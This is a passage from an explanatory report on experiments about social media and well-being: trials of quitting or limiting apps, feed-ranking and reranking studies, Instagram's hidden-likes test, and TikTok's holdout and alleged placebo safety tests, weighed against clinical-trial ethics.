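Smaller trials have asked students to cut down instead of quitting. In *No More FOMO* (2018), Melissa Hunt and colleagues had 143 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania either carry on as usual or limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes each per day. After three weeks, the limited group was less lonely and less depressed than the control group. Anxiety fell in both groups, perhaps because everyone was tracking their use. *Reducing Social Media Use Improves Appearance and Weight Esteem in Youth With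 Emotional Distress* (2023), by Helen Thai and colleagues, studied 220 people aged 17 to 25 with symptoms of anxiety or depression. Those told to limit social media to an hour a day for three weeks felt better about their appearance and weight afterward.

| Trial | Participants | What they gave up | Length | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Mercury pilot | Not stated | Facebook | 1 week | Less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison; size not stated |
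| 2018 midterm trial | 1,661 Facebook users | Facebook | 4 weeks | Well-being 0.09 SD higher |
| Allcott and colleagues, Facebook | 19,857 adults | Facebook | 6 weeks, compared with 1 | Emotional state 0.060 SD better |
| Allcott and colleagues, Instagram | 15,585 adults | Instagram | 6 weeks, compared with 1 | Emotional state 0.041 SD better |
| Hunt and colleagues | 143 undergraduates | All but 10 minutes a day on each of three apps | 3 weeks | Less loneliness and depression |
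| Thai and colleagues | 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25 | All but an hour a day of social media | 3 weeks | Better feelings about appearance and weight |

### The dispute over pooled results

Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, pooled 27 experiments in *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health* (2024). He could not distinguish the average effect from zero, and concluded that the experiments did not show that cutting down on social media improves mental health. Haidt and Rausch, by contrast, use an estimate of 0.22 SD for the average effect on depression in trials of cutting down.

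They replied to Ferguson in Haidt's newsletter, *After Babel*, objecting mainly that he had pooled experiments of very different lengths. When they sorted his studies by duration, the trials that lasted several weeks tended to show an improvement and the shortest ones did not. They attributed the difference to withdrawal, in which people who have just given up a habit feel worse before they feel better.

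An average can hide a pattern like that. Suppose participants end up 0.15 SD worse off in ten short experiments and 0.20 SD better off in seventeen longer ones. The average across all 27 is an improvement of only 0.07 SD, which could easily be statistically insignificant. But Haidt and Rausch divided the studies after Ferguson had published the overall result, and studies can be divided in many ways, so their explanation needed a test on new data.

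The 2020 election trial is a partial test, since it lasted longer than any earlier trial of quitting for at least a week. Quitting Facebook improved depression by only 0.039 SD, and quitting Instagram by 0.026 SD. The gap between those figures and 0.22 SD matters for policy. If 10% of people are above the cut-off for depression, improving everyone's score by 0.22 SD lowers the share to 6.7%, while improving it by 0.039 SD lowers the share to 9.3%.

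Some of the gap may come from the design, since participants gave up only one app and the control group also took a week off. Some of it probably comes from the small size of the other trials. With 143 people in two equal groups, a simple comparison reaches significance only if the observed difference is at least 0.33 SD. If journals prefer significant results, the small trials they publish will tend to overestimate the effect, and so will an average of those trials.

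In another review, Lemahieu and colleagues (2025) pooled ten trials of complete abstinence and found no significant change in mood or life satisfaction. Burnell and colleagues (2025) reviewed a wider set of restrictions and found a small improvement in well-being. Overall, the evidence fits a small average benefit better than no effect or a benefit of 0.22 SD, at least for adults who quit by themselves for a few weeks.

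### Expectations and the first days

People in a trial of quitting Instagram know whether they have quit, because there is no equivalent of the sugar pill used in drug trials. Those who have read for years that social media is bad for them may feel better because they expect to, or they may tell the researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. Since every outcome in the table is self-reported, either could produce at least part of the improvement.

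The control group's one-week break was meant to reduce this problem. Everyone in the 2020 trial knew they were in a study of quitting, and everyone quit for a while, so the two groups differed only in how long they stayed away and how much they were paid. People who give up Facebook for six weeks may still expect a larger effect than people who give it up for one, and Allcott and colleagues say they can't rule out that this influenced the answers. Still, their result is harder to attribute to expectation than Mercury's, if Mercury's pilot compared quitters with people who carried on as usual, as originally planned. With its stricter comparison, the 2020 trial also found a smaller effect than the 0.09 SD in the 2018 trial. Expectation could account for the difference, but so could the election, the sample or the questions asked.

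Withdrawal biases short trials in the opposite direction, making quitting look worse than it is. Mercury's participants reported feeling better despite any discomfort, so withdrawal can't explain that result. It can't explain the small effects in the 2020 trial either, because the final survey began six weeks after people quit and asked about the previous four weeks, leaving out the first two.

### A few weeks in the lives of adults

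In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026), Chris Felton, a researcher at Baylor University, argues that these trials answer a different question from the one most people are arguing about, which is whether social media caused the decline in teenagers' mental health. He says a trial to test that would take teenagers who had never used social media, have some of them join, and follow them for years.

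Joining and quitting social media may not have equal and opposite effects. A girl who has spent two years comparing herself with influencers may keep comparing herself with classmates after she deletes the app, so three weeks away would do little for her, even if a boy who joins at an impressionable age could pick up the same habit in three weeks. Researchers can't check this within a single trial, because people who could join are not yet users and so can't quit.

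A longer break might help more, as the habit fades, or it might help less, since people often return to their usual mood after a change in their lives and the pleasure of having quit may wear off. Felton accepts both possibilities, so the short length of the trials is a reason to be uncertain about the long-term effect, not to assume it is larger.

Age is a more serious gap for anyone designing a feed for teenagers. The 2020 trial excluded everyone under 18, and Felton notes that the participants in such trials are typically adults. The trial's nearest evidence comes from women aged 18 to 24, who improved by 0.111 SD after giving up Instagram (confidence interval roughly 0.04 to 0.18), nearly three times the average. No other group of Instagram users showed a clear effect. On Facebook, by contrast, the effects were larger among people over 35.

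The Instagram finding fits the common worry about young women and is worth testing in younger girls. But the researchers had not planned that comparison, and such findings often fail to replicate. In the 2018 trial, for instance, people who were already unhappy gained the most from leaving Facebook, but the much larger 2020 trial found no significant difference between happier and unhappier people on either app.

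### Friends who stay online

When one person in a trial quits, almost everyone she knows keeps using social media. The previous section described students who would pay for their whole campus to leave TikTok but wanted to be paid to leave by themselves. Felton points out that missing out on social life is only one of four ways other people's use can affect someone who has quit. Friends may also show her videos on their phones, their low moods may spread to her, and institutions may adapt to the apps, as when a school team announces its practices only on Instagram.

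Suppose a girl's own social media use lowers her well-being by 0.05 SD, and her classmates' use lowers it by another 0.10 SD whether or not she has an account. A trial in which she quits alone would measure a benefit of 0.05 SD, although she would gain 0.15 SD if the whole class quit. Vaccine researchers face a similar problem, because a person's risk of infection depends on how many people around her are vaccinated.

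The example could as easily have shown the opposite. If her friends get advice and support online and pass it on to her, she keeps some of the benefits of social media after quitting, and the trial understates what the class would lose if everyone left. The 2020 trial doesn't show which of these effects is larger. Felton therefore argues only that small effects in individual trials are weak evidence against a large effect of mass adoption, not that they are evidence for one.

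The objection matters less for an opt-out like Instagram's, because teenagers choose it individually. Most of their friends will stay on the personalised feed, much as a quitter's friends stay online in a trial.

### Why quitting does not identify a ranking weight

Someone who quits Instagram loses comments, notifications and contact with friends as well as the ranked feed, so an average benefit of 0.06 SD could come from many combinations of gains and losses. For example, posts that invite comparison might harm users by 0.08 SD and late-night scrolling by 0.04 SD, while contact with friends benefits them by 0.06 SD. In that case, ranking those posts lower could help users more than quitting does.

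The result is even harder to interpret because people spent much of the time they saved on other apps. Allcott and colleagues tracked the phones of about a quarter of their participants. Leaving Facebook reduced time on Facebook by 37 minutes a day, but total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, and people spent essentially all of it on other apps. People spent more time on TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and Twitter, among others.

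The Instagram result therefore mostly compares Instagram with other apps, several of which also rank posts by predicted engagement. If this ranking were equally harmful on every app, people who switched from Instagram to TikTok would still be harmed, and the trial would detect little of that harm. If they felt better after switching, the cause is more likely to be something particular to Instagram, such as the kind of photos people post there.

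Mercury's finding on social comparison relates most directly to what a feed contains, but it has the same limitation. People who spend a week off Facebook see fewer posts about other people's lives, so one would expect them to compare themselves with others less. This would happen whether the painful comparisons came from friends' holiday pictures, which many users want to see, or from pictures of strangers' bodies, which a company could penalize in its ranking.

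## Experiments that changed how a feed ranks posts

Researchers who want to know how ranking affects people have to keep them on the app and change only which posts they see or the order of those posts. Companies routinely do this for commercial reasons. Academics have done it with Meta's cooperation and, more recently, without platform help, by altering the feed in users' browsers. Most of these experiments measured political attitudes or time spent. A few also asked people how they felt, and Instagram's internal tests of hiding like counts produced some results for teenagers.

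### Replacing the ranking with date order

In 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a roughly chronological feed for three months. The experiment, published in *Science* in 2023, was part of the same election research as the large trial of quitting. Cunningham and colleagues report that time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that the project's feed experiments changed what people saw but had almost no effect on their political attitudes.

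Showing posts in date order raised the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. A likely reason is that the normal formula also penalises low-quality posts, and date order removes those penalties along with the engagement predictions. The same could happen to a teenager who gets a non-personalised feed under a law or settlement. Her feed would no longer give weight to watch time, but it would also lose any penalty on extreme dieting videos unless the company kept it as a filter.

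Twitter left a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016. A 2022 paper found that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users, and the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher. At a workshop summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, several other platforms said that the drop in use lasts for months or years, so it isn't just a reaction to an unfamiliar feed.

Even a long experiment of this kind only compares more algorithmic ranking with less. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a person with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found in their own ranked feeds and shared.

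Facebook has also tested a new set of weights against an old one. Its 2018 formula, which weighted reshares heavily, was meant to encourage "meaningful social interactions". The company surveyed 100,000 people, comparing those who had the new formula with a holdout group that had gone without it for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. Even if only a tenth of the respondents were in the holdout group, a survey of that size would usually detect an effect of 0.03 standard deviations. This is unusually direct evidence that a company can change its weights a great deal without changing how people feel on average. But both formulas rewarded engagement, and an average over all Facebook users is weak evidence about teenagers, who are a small minority of them.

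### Ranking by what people say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with date order and with users' own judgments. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American adults and collected the first ten tweets in each person's personalised feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

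The tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose expressed more anger than the tweets in date order (0.47 SD) and made readers angrier (0.27 SD). They also made readers slightly sadder, more anxious and happier, by about 0.1 SD each. Readers preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but only by 0.06 SD, and they liked its political tweets less than the political tweets in date order, by 0.18 SD. A tweet can annoy someone briefly without affecting her general well-being, so these reactions to single tweets aren't comparable with the effects on well-being in trials of quitting.

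The researchers then built a third feed for each person. They gave a tweet 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten highest out of about twenty. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness. It also contained fewer hostile political tweets, but almost entirely because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, much of that problem went away.

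No one used the third feed. The study shows which tweets such a ranking would select from a small pool and how people react to them in a survey, but not how months of using the feed would affect people. It also shows why stated preferences need limits. People may sincerely want posts that are bad for them or for others. For example, a teenager with an eating disorder may ask for more diet videos.

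### Reranking feeds in the browser

The largest independent experiment is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition for feed designs intended to improve relations between people who disagree. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report testing five designs on 9,386 American adults for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. Three of the designs came from the competition, and the organisers chose the other two.

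Participants installed a browser extension on their computers. When someone opened Facebook, X or Reddit, the extension sent the text of the first batch of posts, often about 50, to the researchers' server. The server could reorder, remove or add posts before the page displayed them. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so that both groups waited equally long.

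The researchers were mainly interested in affective polarization, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other one. They also measured well-being with five questions from the World Health Organization, such as how often someone had felt calm or woken up rested. The table gives effects in standard deviations, with an asterisk for results that were significant at the 5% level. A negative number in the "experiences" column means people reported worse experiences on the platforms, such as fewer meaningful connections.

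| Design | What it did | Polarization | Experiences | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | 0.003 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | 0.013 |
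| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible sources | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

The effect on polarization is tiny, but the 2020 experiments found no such effect. On a scale of 0 to 100, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points, although the change on that measure alone narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level. Stray and colleagues compare this with a 2025 study by Piccardi and colleagues, who used a similar extension to rank hostile political posts lower on X for ten days and found a change of 2.1 points. Gauthier and colleagues switched people on X between the algorithmic and chronological feeds and found no change in affective polarization. Together these results suggest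 that the effect of a new ranking depends on which posts it promotes or lowers, and that turning the algorithm off is a poor test of what a better algorithm could do.

The 95% confidence interval for the effect on well-being runs from about −0.04 to 0.03 SD, so these designs did not make the average participant noticeably happier or unhappier. But their designers were not trying to change well-being, and participants had little exposure to the designs. They spent only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites on their computers, and the extension couldn't change what they saw on their phones. A company that changed its own formula would affect all the time people spend on its platform, including on phones.

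Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes, or roughly a tenth, on X. If academics can increase use of X while making its posts less divisive, X's own formula wasn't maximizing the time people spent there. A company can't assume that every protection will reduce engagement, or that people will enjoy the result. Add News reduced polarization the most but also made people's reported experiences worse.

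### When the recommender learns from the protection

These experiments all examine how a new ranking affects users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) shows that users' responses can also change the ranking. The paper studies a campaign on one of China's largest short-video apps, in which 28 celebrities recorded clips telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep.

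For a week in the spring of 2022, the platform added a small constant to the scores of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost stopped for each person once a clip appeared in their feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second.

Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues think the clips revealed that some people liked celebrity videos more than the system had predicted. When those people watched, the system updated its predictions and began to recommend more celebrity entertainment to them. The effect is surprisingly large for a boost that added at most one short clip per person, so it would be good for another platform to repeat the experiment. But the explanation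 fits the change in recommendations, which continued after the boost ended.

A company might insert videos about recovery from eating disorders into the feeds of teenagers who watch a lot of diet content. If a girl watches one to the end, the recommender may record an interest in eating disorders and send her more videos about them, including harmful ones. To prevent this, the company could exclude responses to the inserted videos from the recommender's training data. It would also have to keep measuring after the campaign, because the number of girls who watched the recovery video would make the change look like a success even if the recommender then sent them harmful ones.

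The main outcomes in this study were time on the app and the mix of videos, so its results can't show whether anyone slept worse or felt worse.

### Instagram's tests of hiding like counts

In a test code-named Project Daisy, Instagram and Facebook hid the number of likes on other people's posts without changing the ranking formula. Users could still see the count on their own posts. Meta wanted to make teenagers less anxious about how many likes they got, and it also hoped to improve its reputation.

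The most detailed account is *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a draft paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center based on documents that Frances Haugen took from Facebook while she worked there. Among teenagers on Instagram, hiding the counts reduced likes by 1.0% and comments by 2.7%. Their time on the app fell by 0.2%, which is well within the margin of error. Across all users, Instagram's revenue fell by about 1%.

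Meta also surveyed about 5,500 users it classed as younger and 5,900 it classed as older. Their average answers after seven weeks were as follows.

| Question | Younger, likes shown | Younger, likes hidden | Older, likes shown | Older, likes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How good did you feel looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| How much did you care about the number of likes you received? | 2.92 | 2.80 | 2.72 | 2.63 |
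| How often did you compare your likes with other people's? | 2.64 | 2.44 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51 | 3.34 | 3.46 | 3.32 |

Hiding the counts achieved its most direct aim: younger users compared likes less often and cared about them a little less. But they felt no better when they looked at their feeds. If answers to that question had a standard deviation (SD) of about 1, the survey makes an improvement of more than about 0.05 SD unlikely. The paper's summary reports that the project had positive effects on teenagers' well-being, which these averages don't support. Facebook employees were more cautious, writing in a slide for Mark Zuckerberg, "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures," according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Screenagers.

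Instagram launched the feature in 2021 as a setting that users had to switch on. In its complaint against Meta, the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023) lists the "vetoing" of Project Daisy among the company's refusals to adopt measures it allegedly knew could reduce harm to young people. The test results support that claim only if comparing likes counts as a harm in itself. That is a reasonable view, because a 14-year-old may be glad to stop counting likes even if her general mood stays the same. But a regulator that required an improvement in well-being would have rejected the feature.

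### What could replace engagement

A company that wants to put less weight on engagement needs something else to rank by, and there are strong reasons to look for it. In an interview with Rand and Hendrix (2025), *Addressing the "Cursed Equilibrium" of Social Media Algorithms*, Cornell University researcher Cristiana Firullo argues that a recommender can't distinguish someone who watches a video out of enjoyment from someone who watches out of obsession. She hypothesizes that obsessive users send the stronger signal, receive more of the same and become more obsessed. The eSafety Commissioner also warns that people can cheaply use networks of automated accounts to inflate likes, comments and shares.

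Every alternative has a version of the same problem. A measure may be a fair guide to what people value until a system starts ranking by it, because anyone who wants a higher rank then has a reason to raise the measure in whatever way is easiest. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

Survey-predicted value is a platform's estimate of how users would answer a survey about a post, such as Meta's "worth your time" survey. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about single posts. Random sampling makes the answers harder to manipulate than likes, because trolls can't choose to be surveyed, and it stops the heaviest users from dominating the results. But few people see a survey on any given day, so the platform has to predict almost all the answers.

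Even rough predictions of users' answers, with the correlation of about 0.2 mentioned earlier, are useful when a platform has hundreds of posts to choose from. If it showed only the tenth of posts with the highest predictions, users would rate those posts about 0.35 standard deviations above average, compared with about 1.75 if the predictions were perfect. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook included predicted "worth your time" answers when it ranked political posts, which reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

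The company also has a lot of control over the results because it chooses how to word the question. Most people answer 4 or 5 out of 5 when asked if a post was worth their time, so that question barely separates good posts from adequate ones. Former employees have said Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. A company could just as easily choose a question whose answers match engagement, then say it ranks posts by what users value.

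Surveys about single posts also don't measure the effects of repeated exposure. Firullo, who had an eating disorder, describes a feed full of exercise and food videos that were each acceptable but harmful in combination. A girl in that position might truthfully rate every smoothie recipe as worth her time, even if the feed as a whole was harming her.

**Stated preferences.** Users can tell a platform directly what they want through settings and buttons such as "see less like this". These signals are even sparser, because at most platforms no more than a few percent of people use any control over ranking other than choosing whom to follow. Teenagers seem no more likely to use optional tools. At one point, 1.8% of teenagers used Instagram's Take a Break reminder, according to an internal document shown in court during testimony by the app's head, Adam Mosseri (Michigan Public, 2026).

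The few people who use negative feedback buttons provide useful information. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Yet when it trained a model on signals such as clicking the X to dismiss a post and used the predictions in ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%. But people also use these tools against each other. Twitter users have reported posts to advance their own causes, and a group of classmates could report a girl's posts because they dislike her. Some platforms therefore cap how much the signals count, or give less weight to people who misuse them.

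Another approach is to survey a person's values once instead of asking about every post. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that sets ranking weights from such a survey. In one of its studies, 141 people looked at pairs of feeds built from tweets in their own personalised Twitter feeds and tried to pick the one ranked by a particular value. This tested whether people could recognise the change, not whether it was good for them. Teenagers' values may also change before they retake the survey.

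A content quality score rates the post itself, so it is the same for every viewer. It may come from paid raters, fixed rules or a classifier. A classifier can score every post, which makes sparse data much less of a problem, but accuracy is harder to achieve. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge had to drop a classifier for "nuance" because its scores depended mostly on comment length. If a platform had ranked by it, writers would soon have learned to pad their comments. And because a quality score ignores the viewer, it can't protect the few people for whom an ordinary diet video is risky.

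Quality scores may be good for business in the long run. When Facebook removed many of them from its ranking formula for a random group of users, the group saw about 0.4% more posts after a month, but two years later its members were less active than other users. When YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered by three months. A company that relied on a standard test of one or two weeks would have misjudged both changes.

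**Long-term retention.** Platforms can also judge a ranking formula by how many users still come back months later, usually compared with a holdout group. This avoids rewarding posts that grab attention briefly but drive people away. A company can use retention to compare two sets of weights but not to score a single video, because each person provides only one result, months later, that depends on thousands of posts.

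Individual creators can do little to manipulate retention, but the company can raise it by sending more notifications. Retention is a good measure of value only when people feel free to leave, because it also counts a teenager who checks the app compulsively and a student who stays on TikTok only because her friends do.

### Applying adult results to teenagers

Milli and colleagues and Stray and colleagues recruited only adults. Meta reported results from Project Daisy for different ages, which gives some idea of how misleading that might be. Behaviour changed by similar amounts, with likes falling by 1.0% among teenagers and 1.2% among all users. Social comparison changed more among younger users, by 0.20 points rather than 0.11. Neither age group felt better. On this evidence, experiments on adults are a reasonable guide to how a change will affect teenagers' engagement, but they may underestimate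 its effect on how much teenagers compare themselves with others.

The browser experiments are harder to apply to teenagers. They changed only posts with text, on computers, and left photos and videos without captions in place, whereas a teenager on Instagram or TikTok mostly watches video on a phone. The studies also focused on political anger, while parents and regulators worry more about body image, sleep and self-harm. A formula that selects angry political posts for a 40-year-old may plausibly select other provocative material for a 14-year-old, since it predicts engagement in the same way for both. But a measure of hostility between Democrats and Republicans doesn't show how that material affects the 14-year-old.

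Tests of Facebook's 2018 formula, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge and Project Daisy all found average effects on well-being close to zero. These results are a good reason to doubt that modestly changing the weights would make teenagers in general much happier. They are much weaker evidence about a limit on repeated exposure, which none of the three tested and which would mainly affect the few teenagers whose feeds have filled up with one theme.

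People who run these experiments have noticed that narrow aims are easier to achieve. One platform told the workshop that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but found it very difficult to raise general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a 2021 proposal for YouTube's recommender to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the most exposed 5% of users instead of the average user. A company that took this approach with diet videos could succeed completely without changing its average well-being score.

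## TikTok's test that withheld a protection from 10% of US users

In 2021, TikTok began testing a change to its recommender that was meant to stop the feed from showing people long runs of videos about subjects such as sadness, loneliness or extreme dieting. About 90% of its American users got the new version. TikTok kept the other 10%, roughly 15 million people, on the old one to see whether the change reduced use of the app.

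The experiment became public in August 2026, when Bloomberg Businessweek reported on a confidential document TikTok staff wrote in March 2023. A court has sealed the document, so the public knows it only through Bloomberg's reporting, lawsuits that draw on it, and summaries such as The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*.

### How the test worked

TikTok called the experiment a backtest, which keeps a holdout group on the old version after nearly everyone else has the new one. An ordinary A/B test runs before launch. According to The Next Web, the test ran for up to a year, and TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed was less "sticky", meaning that people returned to it less.

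*Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) quotes the document's description of the choice as "a delicate balance" between users' safety and TikTok's ability to measure how the change affected daily use. So the staff knew that a larger control group would leave more people unprotected, and they accepted this to measure use more precisely.

Users had little chance of learning that TikTok was withholding the protection from some of them. In December 2021, TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos that might be harmful if watched repeatedly. It did not say that it would withhold the change from a control group, an omission that Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal later complained about in a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026).

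Accounts differ on whether TikTok never gave some users the protection or took it away after they had it. Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026) describes a new feature that the control group did not receive, while Carville writes that TikTok switched off a safeguard. Taking it away would be harder to defend, because the test would have made some people's feeds worse than before.

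### One account in the control group

One of the accounts belonged to Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from Bayport, New York. TikTok randomly assigned it to the control group on 25 January 2022. He died by suicide in February.

TikTok reviewed his account a year later, after Businessweek had asked the company about teenagers' safety. In his last two weeks he had watched 7,563 videos, or about 540 a day. The reviewers found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but did not break TikTok's rules. Almost 10% broke the rules against normalising suicide or self-harm, according to Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*. According to the document, the test was a reason for what he saw, and the company's protections "did not take effect on this user by design".

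One case cannot show that the test caused his death, because we don't know what he would have watched with the protection in place or whether he would still have died. In a group of 15 million people, some will die by suicide in any month, whatever their feeds contain. At the US rate of about 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year, there would be about 175 such deaths a month. A comparison of suicide rates in the two groups would be much stronger evidence than any single case, but TikTok has not published one.

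*A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See*, on the commentary site Pixel Envy, says the videos "likely played a role" in his death. Even if they did, that would not show that the test was responsible, because the new version might have removed most of those videos or only a few. Someone already in distress may also seek out sad videos, and a recommender that learns from viewing will then supply more.

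The review is better evidence about the kind of protection he lacked. Nearly three quarters of the videos broke no rule, so a moderator checking them one at a time would have left them up. Only a limit on the sequence of videos could have made them less frequent. The 700 or so that did break the rules were a separate failure, because TikTok's rules also applied to the control group.

### Placebo versions of Algo Refresh

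New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has since accused TikTok of a different kind of test. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) describes parts of the state's complaint that a judge unsealed on 7 October 2026. These parts concern Algo Refresh, a tool for people who want to reset their recommendations, for example to escape upsetting videos.

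The complaint alleges that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave thousands of users, including teenagers and children, a feed-reset tool that left their recommendations unchanged, while they believed it had worked. TikTok allegedly compared them with people who got the working tool to see how it affected time on the app and advertising revenue.

According to the complaint, a product manager for digital well-being objected in an internal chat that the feature was about "transparency and control" and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that".

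The placebo has some merit as experimental design. People who reset their feeds may use the app differently just because they expect better videos. If both groups think they have pressed a working button, any difference between them must come from the recommendations. Trials of quitting social media can't separate the effects of expectation from those of quitting as clearly.

Drug trials tell patients beforehand that they may receive a placebo. The people in TikTok's alleged test were not warned, and they had asked for help. A girl might tap Algo Refresh because her feed is full of dieting videos, then see more of them the next day. If she knew that the tool had done nothing, she might block some accounts or delete the app. Because she thinks the tool ran, she may conclude that nothing will help. The backtest withheld a protection that most people in it had never heard of, but the placebo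 could also discourage people from protecting themselves.

### TikTok's answers

TikTok told Bloomberg that the 2022 test was routine and that the company had since refined its testing. When New York's allegations became public, TikTok said that "like most companies" it regularly tests new features to understand how they work. In a court filing, it confirmed that some users in its tests keep "the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. Novak Jones reports that TikTok has broadly denied the state's allegations.

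James says that TikTok made the app "less safe by design" for people in the control group. TikTok can reply that the control group's feed was no more dangerous than everyone's had been before the change. But if the protection worked, that feed was less safe than the one the other 90% had. TikTok would be comparing the control group's feed with the old feed, while New York is comparing it with the feed that TikTok could have given everyone at once.

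The case may not settle which baseline is right. According to New York Supreme Court's *People v. TikTok Inc* (2026), the state is suing under consumer-protection statutes and alleges, among other things, that TikTok misrepresented the app's safety to the public. The placebo tests, if they happened as alleged, fit a claim of deception more closely than the backtest does, because TikTok would have let people believe a specific tool had worked when it hadn't. Chase Nasca's parents brought a wrongful-death suit in 2023. A judge dismissed it under Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and an appeal is pending.

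Blackburn and Blumenthal asked TikTok to answer 13 questions by 1 September 2026. Soon after the deadline, News 12 reported that TikTok had not publicly responded. TikTok later made statements about testing in general, but they do not answer the most important questions, which are whether it considered excluding minors, whether it assessed the risks beforehand, whether it has ever dropped a safety feature because of its effect on engagement, and what the experiment found about how well the protection worked.

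TikTok could have disclosed the test earlier. In May 2023, two months after the internal review, it told Congress in writing that it "does not believe" using the platform had caused anyone to die by suicide, but it didn't mention the test. A single case can't prove that TikTok's feed caused a death or justify confidence that it didn't.

### The dispute over Facebook's mood experiment

People have argued about experiments like this since 2014, when Adam Kramer of Facebook, Jamie Guillory and Jeff Hancock published a study of emotional contagion, the spread of moods from one person to another. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts containing positive words from one group of users and some containing negative words from another. The experiment covered 689,003 people, and those who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote.

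The effect was tiny, but many people were angry that Facebook had tried to alter users' moods without asking. The researchers said users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy. The journal published an expression of concern, saying the study might not have met the usual standards for consent and for letting people opt out. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. Federal research rules mainly cover government-funded research and usually don't apply to a company testing its own feed.

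Blackburn argues that the Kids Online Safety Act, which she wrote with Blumenthal, would help prevent experiments like TikTok's. It would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms to minors such as anxiety, depression and compulsive use. A Senate committee approved it the day after the Businessweek article appeared. But the House has passed a related bill without that duty, and Reddick thinks the Senate version is unlikely to pass this session.

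### Why keep anyone on the old version?

The best argument for holdout groups is that without one, nobody can tell whether a protection works. Suppose the share of sensitive videos in teenagers' feeds falls from 8% to 6% in the month after a change. The change may have caused the fall, or a sad song may have gone out of fashion. If the share in a holdout group falls from 8% to 7% over the same month, the change accounts for only half of the fall.

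Protections can also backfire. The bedtime reminders on the Chinese video app increased late-night use, and the researchers found out only because they had a control group. Medicine has worse examples. In the 1980s, doctors commonly gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. When a trial called CAST tested two of the drugs against a placebo, 7.7% of the patients taking the drugs died, compared with 3.0% of those taking the placebo.

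The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and colleagues have shown that people often object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. A company that never builds a protection avoids this objection because it has no control group, even though it exposes all of its users to the old feed. If courts punish only the company that builds a protection and tests it, they give other companies a reason not to build one.

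These reasons justify keeping some people on the old version for some time, but there are limits on which people a company can choose and how long it can keep them there. Doctors have spent decades working out such limits.

### TikTok's test by the standards of a clinical trial

Doctors may randomly withhold a treatment when experts are genuinely uncertain whether patients are better off with it, a condition known as clinical equipoise. TikTok presumably expected its change to help, or it would not have launched it to 90% of users, but the effect on users' mental health could still have been uncertain. A limit on sad videos might, for instance, cut a grieving teenager off from others in the same position, so this part of the defence is reasonable. But the test reportedly aimed to find out how often people would use the app, not how the change would affect their mental health.

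The table shows the smallest difference that TikTok would have an 80% chance of detecting with control groups of various sizes, assuming 150 million users, one measurement per person and the usual 5% threshold for significance.

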